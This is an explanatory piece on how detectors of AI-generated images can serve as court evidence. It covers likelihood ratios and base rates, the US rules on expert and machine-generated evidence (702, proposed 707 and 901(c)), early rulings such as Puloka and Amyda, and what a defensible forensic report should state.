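The probability that a disputed image is fake depends partly on how common fakes are among images of its kind, so even a well-calibrated score does not give that probability by itself. Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the images are generated. Nine out of ten images with that score are then generated, and because the set is evenly split, the score is nine times as likely for a generated image as for a real one (a likelihood ratio of 9). Where only 1 per cent of images are generated, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 8.3 per cent.

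An examiner can estimate the likelihood ratio by running the detector on authentic and generated images that resemble the disputed one. If 6 per cent of the generated images and 2 per cent of the authentic ones score between 0.85 and 0.95, a score of 0.9 has a ratio of about 3. A single ratio for all flagged images is less informative because it gives an image that barely crosses the threshold the same weight as one far above it. But estimating the ratio for a narrow range of scores requires more test images, since few will fall within that range.

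The examiner can multiply the likelihood ratios of two detectors only if their errors are independent. Two independent flags with a ratio of 2.7 each would give a combined ratio of 7.3, but detectors that both respond to missing sensor noise will tend to wrongly flag the same photographs. Running more detectors also makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, an authentic photograph has a 46 per cent chance of at least one flag, so a report has to list every test, including those that found nothing.

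A Canadian team co-led by Maura Grossman is building a free tool for courts in which several detection algorithms vote. According to *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026), Grossman has tried it twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. Two trials are very few, but they fit the weak results on the NTIRE images.

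### When the detector finds nothing

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the share of fakes that the detector misses divided by the share of authentic images that it passes. For IAPL this is 86.5/95, or 0.91. If a court thought a picture had a 50 per cent chance of being generated, a clean result would lower that to 47.7 per cent. The change is small because the detector passes most images of either kind.

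In AEROBLADE's laboratory test, a clean result would lower the probability that an image is fake from 50 to 4 per cent. This holds only if the disputed image, if generated, would still carry the trace. Suppose resizing and compression have removed the trace from half of the relevant fakes, and the detector flags those only as often as it flags photographs. It then catches 50.5 per cent of the fakes instead of 96, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 34 per cent.

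All these rates also come from images that nobody had tried to disguise. People can remove traces or forge fingerprints, which weakens a clean result as evidence of authenticity and a match as evidence of the image's source.

### Explaining a cue and testing a classifier

Bergmann and colleagues argue for methods whose calculations an analyst can inspect, because the analyst may have to defend the result in court. A neural network with millions of parameters may predict well, but an analyst can only partly determine what influenced a prediction.

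The colour cue for JPEG AI, for example, can be inspected, so an opposing expert can repeat the calculation, point out that ordinary JPEG compression also raises the correlations between colour channels, and ask the first expert to rule out ordinary compression as the cause.

A cue that is easy to explain can still be poor evidence. An examiner can show a courtroom a spectral peak at a period of eight pixels, but the JPEG grid may have caused it. Such cues also miss many fakes that learned detectors catch, as happened when the peak-only detector of Mandelli and colleagues was tested on Starry AI images.

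The case for learned classifiers is that a court can judge a method by its results. An opponent who cannot follow the calculation can still run the software on images of known origin and count the errors. This requires access to the software, which commercial providers may refuse. *86% fake*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, warns that opponents may challenge a proprietary detector that gives a confidence score but no audit trail. Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) points out that judges can protect trade secrets with sealed records and protective orders, which could let the other side's expert examine the software without making its details public.

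Where both are available, a classifier can provide the measured error rate and a cue can help test alternative explanations.

### The reliability rules in the United States

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony about a detector's result in US federal courts. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that judges may consider, including testing, peer review, error rate, standards for using the method, and acceptance among scientists. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article for white-collar lawyers, describes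 mixed results when courts apply these standards to AI evidence.

A detector could satisfy some of these factors and still be unsuited to the case. For example, it may have a low, peer-reviewed error rate that was measured on old GAN images, while the disputed image is a compressed phone picture.

Rule 702 does not clearly cover a detector's score offered without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover it. The first version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required machine-generated evidence to meet the requirements of Rule 702, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule in May 2026 after public comments, many of which called "machine-generated" too broad. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced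 the result, though the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

According to the explanatory note to this draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the result may overcome this by having an expert explain the training and by producing validation studies with low error rates. Under the note, it also matters whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether others can reproduce the output. An opaque classifier could therefore qualify, but a high AUC on its developers' own images would hardly be enough.

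The proposed rule is not in force. The committee decided against a second round of public comment in May 2026, and the Standing Committee, which oversees that committee, sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A September report by U.S. Courts (2026) lists the rule only as under continued consideration. By early November, officials were close to shelving the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

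### Challenging a picture as a deepfake

Under current Rule 901, a party offering a picture needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for disputes about generative AI but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, the challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

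A detector's flag alone would seldom justify the first step. With a likelihood ratio of 2.7, a flag raises the probability of fabrication to 50 per cent only if the other evidence already puts it at 27 per cent. Judges do not calculate this way, but the example shows how much other evidence such a flag needs.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of fact that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed as support for a challenge. They include anomalous metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, and unexplained edits or compression artefacts, but not detector scores. Federal judges gave similar answers in a survey summarised in Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Some would look for a specific glitch, others for a contradicting fact, such as proof that the person had never been to the place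 in the picture.

The committee sees little urgency because few judges have encountered the problem. Of the 931 federal judges who answered the survey, only fifteen reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey would miss fakes that nobody challenged, and it did not cover state courts.

### Rulings so far

As of late 2026, no published ruling appears to address whether a detector of generated images meets Rule 702. In a review on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Mitchell found few court cases that involved alleged deepfakes, and their results were very inconsistent.

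The closest ruling concerns AI enhancement. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered a phone video that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that, under cross-examination, the videographer did not know what the system had been trained on or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's analyst testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, so most of the displayed pixels came from the algorithm. The court excluded the video for reasons that, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI Enhanced Video in Trial*, included the software's opaque methods and the danger of a long trial within the trial about the software.

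The part of the ruling about invented detail would not apply to a detector, which adds none to the evidence. The objection to opaque methods could apply, and an expert who knows nothing about a detector's training images would struggle to answer it.

Other courts have dealt with deepfake claims without a detector. In *State v. Amyda*, a defendant argued that AI could have fabricated a video of sexual abuse. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld its use as evidence because the victim had recognised the room, the clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

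The Canadian Judicial Council has issued similar guidance for judges. Mach (2026) reported its release in October in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The guidance is not binding, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. It advises judges to decide a deepfake claim on the evidence, rather than accept it merely because the technology exists or dismiss it without consideration.

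### What a defensible report states

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a general guideline on evaluative reports in 2015. Under it, examiners should compare at least two hypotheses and report how probable the findings are under each, not how probable the hypotheses are. In its example verbal scale, a likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 gives "weak support", where the IAPL flag would fall, and one between 10 and 100 gives "moderate support".

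The hypotheses have to match the dispute. "Stable Diffusion generated this picture" and "a phone took this picture, and someone sent it through WhatsApp" are specific enough to test, but "fake" and "real" are not. The examiner should then report the file's known history, including who supplied it, its format and size, and any steps that could have added or removed traces. If the history is unknown, the examiner should explain how the result would change under each plausible history.

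Validation images need the same history as the disputed file. Suppose an examiner takes 1,000 photographs from the same phone model and 1,000 images from the candidate generators, and sends them all through the messaging service that carried the disputed file. At a threshold fixed in advance, the detector flags 50 of the photographs and 600 of the generated images. The report could then state that a flag is about 12 times as probable for an image from one of these generators as for a photograph from this phone model.

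The report should give the uncertainty as well. If the examiner had tested only 100 photographs and the detector had flagged 5, the true false-positive rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. With the same true-positive rate of 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio could be from about 5 to 28. This range accounts only for chance variation in the test, not for the possibility that the image came from a generator the examiner left out.

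Evidence from outside the pixels can be much stronger. An original file may show what an editor changed, and other photographs of the same event may confirm or contradict the scene. Metadata can support a claim about the camera or the time, but von Stryk and Keuper note that people can copy or forge it. Signed provenance records, such as the Content Credentials of the C2PA standard, are harder to forge because a cryptographic signature reveals later changes to the signed file. They show which device or program signed the file, but they don't prove that the scene was real, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

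A generator's watermark can be direct evidence of an image's source if the examiner knows how often the test finds the watermark in unmarked images and how easily someone could forge it. A missing watermark or signature means little, because many tools and cameras add none. An examiner also cannot check for every watermark with one test, because each company has its own system, as OpenAI's Shira Anderson told the committee in October 2026.

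People sometimes discover a fabrication without examining the file. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The public record does not show how the material was made, or that any forensic test exposed it.
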